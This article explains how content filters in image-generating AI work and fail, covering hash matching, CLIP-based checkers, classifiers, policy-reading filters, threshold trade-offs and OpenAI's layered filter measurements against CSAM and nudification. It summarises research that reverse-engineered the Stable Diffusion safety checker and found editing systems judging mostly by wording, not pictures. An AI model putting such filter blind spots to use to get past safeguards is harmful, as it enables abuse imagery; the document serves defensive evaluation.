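# Content safety filters in generative AI: how they work, where they fail, and how their use can be proved

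## What is a content filter in a generative AI system?

A content filter is a check that stops a generative AI system from accepting or producing material that its operator forbids. Generative AI systems make text, images, sound or video from a user's instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. The filter is separate software from the model that generates the material. It examines a text request, an uploaded file or a finished output, and either passes it on or blocks it. A content filter is one kind of guardrail, which is engineers' term for any safety check that runs around a model while people are using it.

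A filter is separate from the model. A model can decline a request without any filter because its developer trained it to, which is usually called a model refusal. To change what a model refuses, the developer has to retrain it or rewrite its standing instructions, whereas a filter can be changed on its own. But a filter protects only the places where somebody runs it. Anyone can download, run and change the files of an open-weight model, so its users can leave the filter out.

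Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight image generator, came out in 2022 with an optional safety checker, a second model that examined the finished picture. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* says the checker is based on CLIP, a general image-recognition model, and is meant to identify "NSFW" (not safe for work) images. Most of the card's other fields, including the licence, contain only a note that more information is needed. Companies that ran generators on their own machines could use filters that users couldn't turn off, and they added more of them. For the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists checks on prompts, output frames, audio transcripts, comments and written scene descriptions. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), text classifiers ran before the image generator, and another model checked both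 inputs and outputs. The next major version, in September, added a check that examines an uploaded picture together with the instruction about it.

### The path of one request

A user might upload a photograph of a person to ChatGPT and ask it to alter the image. Together, OpenAI's documents describe five points where this request can be stopped before any picture appears.

The system can reject the uploaded file regardless of the instruction. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes two checks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). One is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers use a kind of fingerprint that still matches after somebody resizes or compresses the image. Hash matching cannot find a picture that nobody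 has catalogued, so OpenAI also runs a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a forbidden category. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, supplies the classifier and part of the fingerprint library. If the photograph here is an ordinary one of a clothed adult, it passes both checks.

The next check covers the user's instruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes policy checks, run by a language model, that assess the request before it reaches the image generator. A request that fails these checks never reaches the generator. Separately, the chat model that the user is talking to can decline the request at about this stage, also based on its wording alone.

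A request that passes the earlier checks reaches the image system, where a monitor examines all the text and images that the generator is about to receive. OpenAI calls this monitor a safety reasoning model and trains it to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. Examining text and images together is important for edits. A filter that checked only one or the other could reasonably pass a holiday photograph, and could also pass an instruction about clothing, which would be harmless if the picture showed a shop mannequin. Together, they may be a request for nudification, the use of AI to alter a photograph so that a clothed person appears undressed.

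If the monitor finds nothing wrong, the generator makes the image, and the monitor checks it before the user sees it. This is the most expensive stage at which to stop a request, because the provider has already paid for the computation. It is also the only stage at which a filter can check the generated picture. The earlier checks only predict what the generator will produce, and generators sometimes produce things nobody asked for. People in the field often call the checks on text the prompt layer and the checks on uploaded or generated pictures the image layer. How much each layer adds has to be measured.

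OpenAI can still act after an image has reached the user. It monitors use of its services both live and afterward, and human experts may review a conversation when a classifier flags possible child abuse. OpenAI bans users who try to upload or generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives such reports. These measures cannot recall an image that has already been delivered, but they can prevent the user from generating more.

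Other providers have built similar systems. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026), Runway, which makes AI video tools, scans everything users provide against databases of known CSAM and runs a classifier to look for new material. It uses separate classifiers to look for attempts to create CSAM. Runway's staff review every flagged item by hand, and the company sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025.

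Many apps send their users' requests to OpenAI's models through a programming interface, and the app's developer may run its own filters before OpenAI's. This can make it hard to tell who is responsible for a bad request, since OpenAI may see the developer's account but not the person typing. OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable, scrambled identifier for each user, so that the whole app is less likely to lose access because of one person's misuse.

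### Four events that look like one refusal

Most of these outcomes look alike to the user, who receives either no picture or the wrong one, perhaps with an apology, though any of four different things may have happened.

The model may have declined the request. Declining is a learned behaviour of the generating model itself, and the sentence the user reads may be the only trace of it.

The model may also have changed the request into a safer one. OpenAI trains the "thinking" mode of its image generator, which reasons before it draws, to turn a harmful request into an acceptable one, a technique it calls Safe Completions. The user still gets an image, but a milder one than they asked for. Testers can easily overlook this. Someone who counted error messages would record a successful attack because there was none, and someone who looked only at the images would credit a filter that had never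 acted.

A filter block happens outside the model, when a separate check returns a verdict and the software stops. The terms in company documents can be misleading. OpenAI calls its policy checks on the prompt "upstream refusals", but they are filter blocks in this sense because a separate check makes the decision.

An account restriction applies to the user rather than to a single request. In November 2026, OpenAI announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a user who tries to find abusive material in ChatGPT gets a warning, loses the flagged conversation and cannot use the service for 24 hours, except for specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure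 of the account or a report to the authorities. This appears to be more lenient than the immediate ban that OpenAI described in 2025 for people who upload or generate such material. Users who circumvent safeguards may also lose access, according to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). During a suspension every request fails, even one for a birthday card, so the failure doesn't show how a filter would have classified the request.

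If a system "refused" a given percentage of bad requests, the refusals may have come from the model's training, the filters, or both. If they came mostly from the training, the percentage predicts little about what the filters would do with another model.

### Three classes of sexual material

Filters for sexual content have to deal with three sorts of material, and the fact that settles the decision is different in each.

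Lawful adult content shows or describes consenting adults. Providers largely choose whether to permit it, and their choice can depend on the audience. For example, OpenAI does not let developers offer sexually explicit or suggestive content in tools aimed at minors. A filter can apply the provider's rule by examining the item, because most of the evidence is in the text or picture itself. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which documents a free moderation model for app builders, defines the category "sexual" as content meant to arouse sexual excitement or promote sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness. Some items, such as life drawings, will be hard to classify under this definition.

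Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person that somebody made or shared without that person's consent. A classifier cannot determine consent from the image alone. If a couple takes a photograph together and one of them publishes it a year later against the other's wishes, the file itself has not changed. The sample output in Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference*, the manual for a commercial classifier, has scores for "pornography", "csam" and "other", but none for consent. An intimate picture of an adult would presumably score as pornography whether or not the adult had agreed to it.

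A provider therefore has to rely on indirect signs. It can check whether the subject looks like a real person, whether the user started from a photograph and whether the instruction would sexualise the result, then block requests that meet all three conditions. This rule stops abusers, but it also stops adults who want to alter pictures of themselves. The provider accepts this because it has no dependable way to tell the two groups apart.

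For CSAM, the deciding question is age rather than consent. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI forbids it "whether or not any portion is AI generated". Providers therefore have no choice about whether to allow it, and they have more to do than block it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from an organisation that offers free safety software, notes that organisations can get the free classifiers for new CSAM only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. If a filter misses CSAM, the abuse material stays in circulation, while a false alarm about a young-looking adult may put an innocent user under suspicion of a serious crime. Providers also cannot freely test how their filters handle such material because, as OpenAI points out, American law forbids stress-testing a model with CSAM, even simulated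 CSAM.

A filter built for one class of content can miss another without any warning. OpenAI's moderation model has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category works only on text. For an image, the model returns a score for "sexual" but none for the age of the person shown. OpenAI therefore tells developers that the model is not a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

A provider that forbids all sexual content avoids only some of these distinctions. Its filter no longer has to assess consent, but the provider still has to separate CSAM from the rest, because an error message is enough for adult pornography but not for CSAM. A total ban also excludes lawful material. At the training stage, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American advocacy group, urged in a letter to OpenAI that developers remove adult pornography, CSAM and image-based sexual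 abuse from training data, and McDowell reports that Runway keeps sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training.

### Recall, precision, threshold and over-blocking

A classifier produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the system blocks an item or sends it to a reviewer. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier that gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. OpenAI's moderation model returns both scores and yes-or-no flags, so a developer can use OpenAI's flags or apply a different threshold to the scores.

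The ten images in this table are invented. The policy forbids four of them, and the last two columns show the results of applying a strict and a loose threshold to the same scores.

| Image | Score | Does the policy forbid it? | Block above 0.80 | Block above 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | Yes | Caught | Caught |
| B | 0.91 | Yes | Caught | Caught |
| C | 0.84 | Yes | Caught | Caught |
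| D | 0.72 | No | Allowed | Over-blocked |
| E | 0.55 | No | Allowed | Over-blocked |
| F | 0.41 | Yes | Missed | Caught |
| G | 0.33 | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| H | 0.20 | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| I | 0.09 | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| J | 0.02 | No | Allowed | Allowed |

Recall is the share of forbidden items that the filter catches. With the threshold at 0.80, it catches three out of four, so recall is 75%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually forbidden. At 0.80, all three flagged items are forbidden, so precision is 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches image F and raises recall to 100%, but it also flags D and E, which the policy allows, so precision falls to four out of six, or about 67%. Blocking allowed material in this way is called over-blocking. Only a better classifier could classify all ten correctly, because D and E score higher than F and no threshold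 can fix that.

The table makes the filter look more precise than it would be on most services, because four of its ten images are forbidden and the usual share is far smaller. Suppose that 100 images in a million are forbidden, and that the loose threshold still catches all of them while wrongly flagging a third of the rest. Recall is still 100%, but the filter flags about 333,400 images to find those 100, so its precision is 0.03%. Whether a filter is usable at a given threshold therefore depends partly on how common forbidden images are on the service.

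Precision can also improve without any loss of recall. OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier, released in November 2026, would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. Each flag would therefore be nearly twice as likely to be right. Human reviewers would have about half as many images to check, which would also reduce their exposure to distressing pictures.

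Precision is much easier to check in service than recall, because reviewers can count how many of the filter's flags were correct. At fal, a company that tried the new classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. Nobody routinely reviews the millions of images that a filter lets through, so estimating recall usually requires a test set with known labels. A developer can also use such a set to calculate the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over every possible threshold and is 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI reports that its moderation model scores 0.950 on sexual text and 0.872 on sexual text involving minors.

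Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that organisations need such published figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in a human reviewer. They also point out that, in OpenAI's own evaluation, the new classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. An average would hide this gap. If the test images resemble those encountered in practice, a single threshold gives Black children markedly less protection than children in the other groups.

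## How does a filter decide what to block?

The simplest filters compare a file with a list of files that people have already judged. Others estimate what a file or sentence contains, even if nobody has seen it before, and the newest take the provider's written policy as input and apply it. Large services combine several methods because the methods differ in cost and make different mistakes.

### Hash matching

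The fingerprint in hash matching, called a hash, is a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file. A service can look up a hash in a list very quickly, and it doesn't have to store the illegal files.

Exact hashes, also called cryptographic hashes, almost never match unless two files are identical in every bit. If a messaging app compresses a photograph, the bits change and the new file gets a completely different hash, even though the picture looks the same to a person.

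A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so it survives changes of this kind. One example is PDQ, which OpenAI recommends to developers. Facebook released it so that smaller companies and non-profits could find abusive content and share hashes with each other, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). PDQ first shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring areas. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of broad and fine patterns of light and dark. This produces a 16 by 16 grid of values, each measuring the strength of one pattern. PDQ writes a 1 for every value above the grid's median and a 0 for the rest, so the hash is always 256 bits long. Compression shifts the values a little, but few cross the median, so most of the bits stay the same.

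To compare two pictures, the service counts the bits that differ between their hashes, called the Hamming distance. PDQ's specification recommends treating two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer of their 256 bits, according to the documentation of a Go library for PDQ on pkg.go.dev. If the hash bits of unrelated pictures were random, about 128 would differ and accidental matches would be extremely rare, but real pictures are less random. The specification also recommends discarding any hash with a quality score of 49 or less, because a nearly blank picture has too few features to identify it.

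The match distance is a threshold. Facebook's technical paper on PDQ, as quoted on another library's pkg.go.dev page, leaves its value to the system's designer but suggests that 30, 20 or less works well. A shorter distance produces fewer accidental matches but misses more altered copies.

The provider also needs a list to match against. OpenAI warns developers that some suppliers offer only the matching software or only the list. NCMEC keeps lists of known CSAM, including one of AI-generated material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, runs a matching service for small companies that qualify.

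Hash matching finds only known files because it doesn't examine what a picture shows. An image generator normally makes a new picture every time, so hash matching is useful mainly for checking uploads. It can catch a generated picture only after somebody has found it, reviewed it and added its hash to a list.

### Embedding comparison

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item's content, so items with similar content get similar lists. CLIP, the image-recognition model behind Stable Diffusion's safety checker, produces embeddings for both pictures and text. Its developers trained it on pictures with captions, so the embedding of a dog picture is close to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog". A filter's designers can therefore represent a forbidden concept by embedding a few words, without collecting any forbidden pictures.

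The filter turns the picture into a vector *e* and compares it with a stored vector *c_i* for each forbidden concept. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*e*, *c_i*) = (*e* · *c_i*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*c_i*‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold *t_i*, and the filter blocks the picture if cos(*e*, *c_i*) exceeds *t_i* for at least one concept.

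Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker worked this way. Boykis (2022) writes in a blog post that the checker embedded each generated picture with CLIP and compared the result with 17 fixed concept vectors before the user saw anything. The developers set a number for each concept by hand and kept the concepts secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation.

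The checker had a second, shorter list of three "sensitive" concepts, which could not block a picture by themselves. According to the code of Bumblebee, a software library with its own version of the checker, if a picture exceeded the threshold for any sensitive concept, the checker added 0.01 to the picture's similarity score for each forbidden concept. Suppose a forbidden concept had a threshold of 0.200 and a picture scored 0.195. The picture would normally pass, but if it also exceeded the threshold for a sensitive concept, its score would rise to 0.205 and the checker would block it.

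The method takes little compute, but an image can be close to a concept in CLIP's space without showing it. Boykis started investigating the filter because it had blocked a picture of dolphins. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) did not use the checker to measure inappropriate images because it raised too many false alarms. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered the checker in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it targeted sexual content but not violence. The design therefore did not stay secret for long, and Rando and colleagues complain that the secrecy had meanwhile made it hard for developers who used the model to understand the filter's limits or improve it.

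### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden material from examples. People label a large collection of items by category, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to bring its scores closer to those labels. The classifier can then score new items. This method does not require a short description of the forbidden category. The examples can also include difficult lawful items, such as medical photographs, that a concept vector might confuse with forbidden ones.

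The provider can also use the score to decide what people should review first. Google's Content Safety API, a free tool for finding CSAM, gives each image or video a priority for human review, with higher priority for files more likely to contain abuse.

How well a classifier works depends on the examples used to train it. Schramowski used a classifier called Q16, trained on pictures that people had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral). Pictures with an average rating below 2.5 served as examples of inappropriate content. But the collection contained hardly any explicit nudity, so Q16 did poorly on pornography, and Schramowski had to add a separate nudity detector.

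CSAM is illegal to possess, which limits who can train a classifier on it. OpenAI had NCMEC's help building the classifier it released in November 2026. Other suppliers sell proxy systems, which avoid the problem by combining indirect signals such as nudity and estimated age. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that these systems miss abuse that doesn't fit their signals. It also says that engineers comparing products usually can't find out which method a supplier uses, or how its errors vary with gender and skin tone, so they may set the threshold wrongly.

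The labels also determine the policy that the classifier applies. If a provider decides to allow artistic nudity, a classifier trained on examples where it was labeled as forbidden will keep flagging it. The provider may be able to adjust a threshold, but if the category itself has changed, somebody has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

### Filters that read a written policy

A language model can apply a rule that was not in its training data. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight language models built for this purpose. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of text. The model reasons in writing about whether the policy covers the text and then returns a label. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy.

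Researchers usually grade these filters with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A filter with 100% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 67%. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation test set that OpenAI published in 2022. GPT-5-thinking, a general model that OpenAI describes as much larger, had an F1 of 79.8%. In a harder test, OpenAI gave the filters several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was correct on 46.3% of the items, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal filter, on 52.2%.

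OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning from the policy. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so it is difficult to apply to everything on a platform. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which items Safety Reasoner examines. Sometimes Safety Reasoner works in the background while the user carries on, and OpenAI intervenes later if it finds something unsafe. Given these limitations, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle policies, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where an explained label matters more than a fast one.

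OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that don't reflect the developer's policy. A reviewer can use the reasoning to find out why an item might be forbidden, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached its label.

gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text. Several open filters from 2026 also read images, and they are smaller. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a filter from the French company Mistral that has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, against 20 billion for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Shieldstral turns every rule into a yes-or-no question about the item, such as whether it promotes violence. It gives no reasons. The filter reads the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no", *z*_yes and *z*_no, and converts them into one number:

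*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

If *z*_yes is 2 and *z*_no is 1, *s* is about 0.73. The standard threshold is 0.5, so this item would count as a violation.

On text, Shieldstral's average F1 was 84.9%, the same as the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard's. On unfamiliar written policies, Shieldstral reached 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1%, so reasoning and size still helped when the rule was new. On images, Shieldstral averaged 83.8% and the next-best filter 77.6%. Much of Shieldstral's ability to follow new rules seems to come from one training method. Calvi and colleagues paired the same text with two questions, one about a rule it broke and one about a similar rule it didn't break, so the model could not succeed just by recognising that the text was unpleasant. In a validation test, adding such data raised recall from 46% to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to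 76%.

NVIDIA's filter takes the user's request, an image and the assistant's answer together. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.81 on two tests that combine images and text, and 0.85 on custom policies. Users can switch the filter's reasoning on or off, but switching it on did not consistently improve F1. In tests by Calvi and colleagues, the filter was less effective on images without a conversation. Developers choose the tests they report for their own filters, so small differences between these scores don't establish which filter is better.

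A third design, from the Chinese company Ant Group, is meant to reason only about difficult items. The filter in *SingGuard* (2026) first answers only "safe" or "unsafe", and stops there if the probability of that answer is high enough. Otherwise it marks each rule in the policy as broken, not broken or not applicable, then gives a final answer, which can overturn the first. When the rules changed at the time of use, the version that always reasons was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

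A filter can do well on many of these tests without reading the policy, because most things that look forbidden are forbidden under most policies. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a test to expose this. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 combinations, choosing the policies so that nearly every image was allowed under some and forbidden under others. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity in a clinical picture that a family service would block. Besides F1, they calculated a score that gives a filter credit only if its verdict changes correctly when the policy changes.

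Most existing filters failed to adapt when the policy changed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduced SafeGuard-VL to follow changing policies, but the filter had an average F1 of 51.0 and a policy-change score of only 4.0 out of 100. Gemini 3 Flash, Google's general model, had an F1 of 70.6 and a policy-change score of 50.6. Song and colleagues' filter did best, with 76.9 and 72.1, while people reached an F1 of 90.1. Even Song and colleagues' filter did worse on unfamiliar policies, with its F1 falling from 86.8 on policies like those in its training to 67.0 on new ones. A provider that rewrites its policy should therefore test the filter again before relying on it.

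### Why edits need the picture and the instruction together

A harmless picture and a harmless instruction can together make an unsafe request, as in the nudification example earlier. *SingGuard* includes test cases of this kind. Two filters that check the picture and the instruction separately, and can each block on their own, can't handle such a request well. To stop it, one of them has to block every use of that picture or every use of that instruction, and most of those uses are legitimate.

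A filter that checks only the original image can also block edits it should allow. For example, it would block a request to blur the injuries in a violent photograph, even though the edit would make the picture less harmful.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far real editing systems take both the picture and the instruction into account. They collected 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, in 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. They paired each picture with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three were requests to make the picture safer, and three were harmful. Because every picture had the same instructions, any difference in how the systems treated safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

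The systems reacted mostly to the written instruction rather than the picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1% of requests with harmful instructions, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%, respectively. When the instruction was harmful, the share of edits each system allowed differed by less than half a percentage point between safe and unsafe pictures. Both systems also blocked about a fifth of requests to make an unsafe picture safer.

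Sexual content was an exception. OpenAI's system allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in this category but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones, while Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. For hateful pictures, OpenAI's system allowed a slightly higher share of edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have had more than a decade to improve nudity classifiers, whereas recognizing hateful or political content depends more on context.

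These percentages cover whole systems, so they include model refusals as well as filter blocks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph that already exists. They tested gpt-image-1-mini, not the later OpenAI system, which monitors pictures and instructions together. But the results show that a system can have a good image classifier and a good text filter and still judge many edits by the wording alone.

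### Choosing a threshold when forbidden images are rare

All of these methods except exact hashing use a threshold. Suppose again that a service checks one million images, 100 of them forbidden. This time its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in every thousand allowed images.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 images, 100 of which are forbidden. It catches 90 of the forbidden images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are forbidden, is therefore 90 out of roughly 1,090, or about 8%. Yet it classifies about 99.9% of all the images correctly.

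On a test set in which half the images were forbidden, the same filter would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of about 95%. On the million images above, its F1 is about 15%. ROOST praises OpenAI for warning about this difference in the documentation of its CSAM classifier, because a team that plans its human review from test-set precision could have far too few reviewers.

The middle row of the next table shows the filter just described. The other two rows show invented but plausible results for the same filter with a lower and a higher threshold.

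| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Forbidden images caught | Forbidden images missed | Allowed images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 98% | 1% | 98 | 2 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Higher | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 30 | about 100 | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the lower one catches eight more forbidden images but wrongly flags about 9,000 more allowed ones, or more than 1,100 for each additional forbidden image caught. Raising it from the middle setting to the higher one wrongly flags about 900 fewer allowed images but misses 20 more forbidden ones.

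A false-positive rate of 0.1% is low by current standards. Singh and colleagues measured 3.0% for NVIDIA's filter on harmless documents, diagrams and exam questions, and 2.6% for the best competing filter. At 3.0%, the service in the example would wrongly flag about 30,000 images, and its precision would be 0.3% even if it still caught 90 of the 100. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer errors, because most of the mistakes came from forms and scanned pages, which can look like private information. NVIDIA's filter also checks for many kinds of harm at once, which creates more chances for error.

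Some filters catch a lot of harmful content only because they block so many requests overall. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a comparison of filters that handle several kinds of media, gives the small general model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for utility, because it labelled many harmless requests as harmful. Its safety score alone would make it look like a fairly good filter. The best model in the comparison, MiMo-V2.5, was also a general model with no special training as a filter, and scored 91.9 on safety, utility and reliability combined. It has 311 billion parameters, so it would be expensive to run on every image.

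The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the user only sees an error message and can try again, a service may accept wrongly blocking one allowed image in a thousand. In the example, most of the people reported would be innocent if a flag led directly to a police report. A provider can therefore apply two thresholds to the same score, a lower one to block the image and a higher one to send it to a reviewer, who decides whether to report it.

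It can also put a second filter behind the first. In the example, the first filter flags 98 forbidden images and about 10,000 allowed ones at the lower threshold. Suppose a slower model that reads the policy then examines only these images, catches 95% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 93 forbidden images and 100 allowed ones, which raises precision to 48%, and would examine only about 1% of the traffic. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because different filters are likely to misclassify the same images. The second filter also cannot catch the two forbidden images that the first one missed.

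## How much does each layer of filtering add?

A second filter helps only if it catches things that the first one misses. Two filters that each catch 90% of forbidden images would together catch 99% if their mistakes were unrelated, but only 90% if they failed on the same images. Each filter's own catch rate doesn't show how many of the same images they miss. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test that also counted the overlap between two layers, so readers can work out what each one added.

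### The system in April 2026

ChatGPT Images 2.0 used text classifiers before generation, a monitor that checked the inputs and the finished picture, and review after delivery. As part of that review, automated systems and human reviewers also looked for continuing misuse involving biological risks, and OpenAI suspended some of the accounts responsible.

The biological checks resulted from OpenAI's own testing. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the model's images, which could be infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice produce something dangerous. OpenAI therefore wrote a biological-risk policy specifically for images and tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind. It reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text systems, but published no figures from the test.

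The main test is much more informative, but it covers only the prompt layer and the image layer's check on finished pictures. It gives no separate figure for the check on inputs or for later review.

### What the two layers caught

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its policy, across all the categories it tracks. The generator made 3,112 images from these prompts. An automated grader judged each image ten times. By the consensus of those judgments, 685 images (22.0%) broke the policy and the other 2,427 were acceptable.

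OpenAI then checked whether each layer would have caught each of the 685 bad images. In normal use, the prompt layer would have stopped many of these requests, leaving the image layer with no image to examine. Testing both layers on the same images shows how many both would have caught.

The image layer caught 598 of the 685 (87.3%), and the prompt layer caught 529 (77.2%). At least one layer caught 658 (96.1%), and 27 got past both. The other figures in this table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

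| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

How much a layer adds depends on which layers are already in place. The image layer alone would miss 87 bad images and the prompt layer alone would miss 156, but using both would cut the misses to 27. Adding the image layer to the prompt layer would therefore catch 129 more images, while adding the prompt layer to the image layer would catch 60 more. The prompt layer is far from redundant, even though it has lower recall and never examines the picture. It could also have stopped 529 of these images before the generator did any work.

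### Shared blind spots

If the two layers failed independently, the chance that both would miss a bad image would be the product of their separate miss rates:

(87 / 685) × (156 / 685) ≈ 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029

For 685 images, that gives about 20 misses, but the actual number was 27, about a third more. In the table, the prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. Some images were apparently hard for both layers, perhaps because borderline pictures tend to come from borderline requests.

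The difference is only seven images, though. If the layers were independent and had the same totals, chance would produce 27 or more shared misses about 4% of the time. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of a shared blind spot, and the blind spot looks small. A provider that ran two classifiers trained on the same labels, for instance, could have a much larger one.

### 3.9% or 0.9%

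The same 27 misses produce two very different percentages. They are 3.9% of the 685 bad images and 0.9% of all 3,112 images.

The 3.9% is the chance that a bad image gets through the filters once it has been made. The 0.9% describes the whole system, including how often the generator makes an acceptable image from a bad prompt. OpenAI's figure of 99.1% "safe output" is 100% minus that 0.9%, and most of the images behind it needed no filter. The 0.9% is also easy to change by choosing different prompts. If OpenAI had added another 3,112 prompts that all produced harmless pictures, it would have fallen to 0.4% with the same filters, while the 3.9% would have stayed the same.

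Neither percentage is the rate at which ordinary users see forbidden images, as OpenAI warns. That rate also depends on what share of all requests resemble those in the test, which the test doesn't measure. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, a share of one in 10,000 would mean 400,000 such requests and roughly 3,500 bad images delivered each week. A share of one in a million would mean about 35 bad images.

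Neither percentage measures over-blocking. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 2,427 acceptable images the layers would have blocked. This matters more with two layers, because the second can add false alarms as well as correct blocks. If each layer wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable images, together they would wrongly block up to 2%.

### When the model makes fewer bad images

OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode, which it trains with Safe Completions. Conventional refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and either comply or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the method for its text models, describes training that judges the answer instead. The model first learns to reason about the written policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including answers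 that help only indirectly. A partial or redirected answer can therefore receive a higher reward than a flat refusal. For an image, the model might draw the battlefield a user asked for but leave out the mutilated bodies.

Thinking mode made so few bad images on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough for a measurement of recall.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
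| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image-layer recall | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt-layer recall | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Bad images were about 3.3 times rarer with thinking mode, but the share of them that got past the filters was about 3.2 times as high, so nearly as many reached the user. For 3,112 images, thinking mode would have made about 208 bad ones instead of 685, and about 26 would have reached the user instead of 27.

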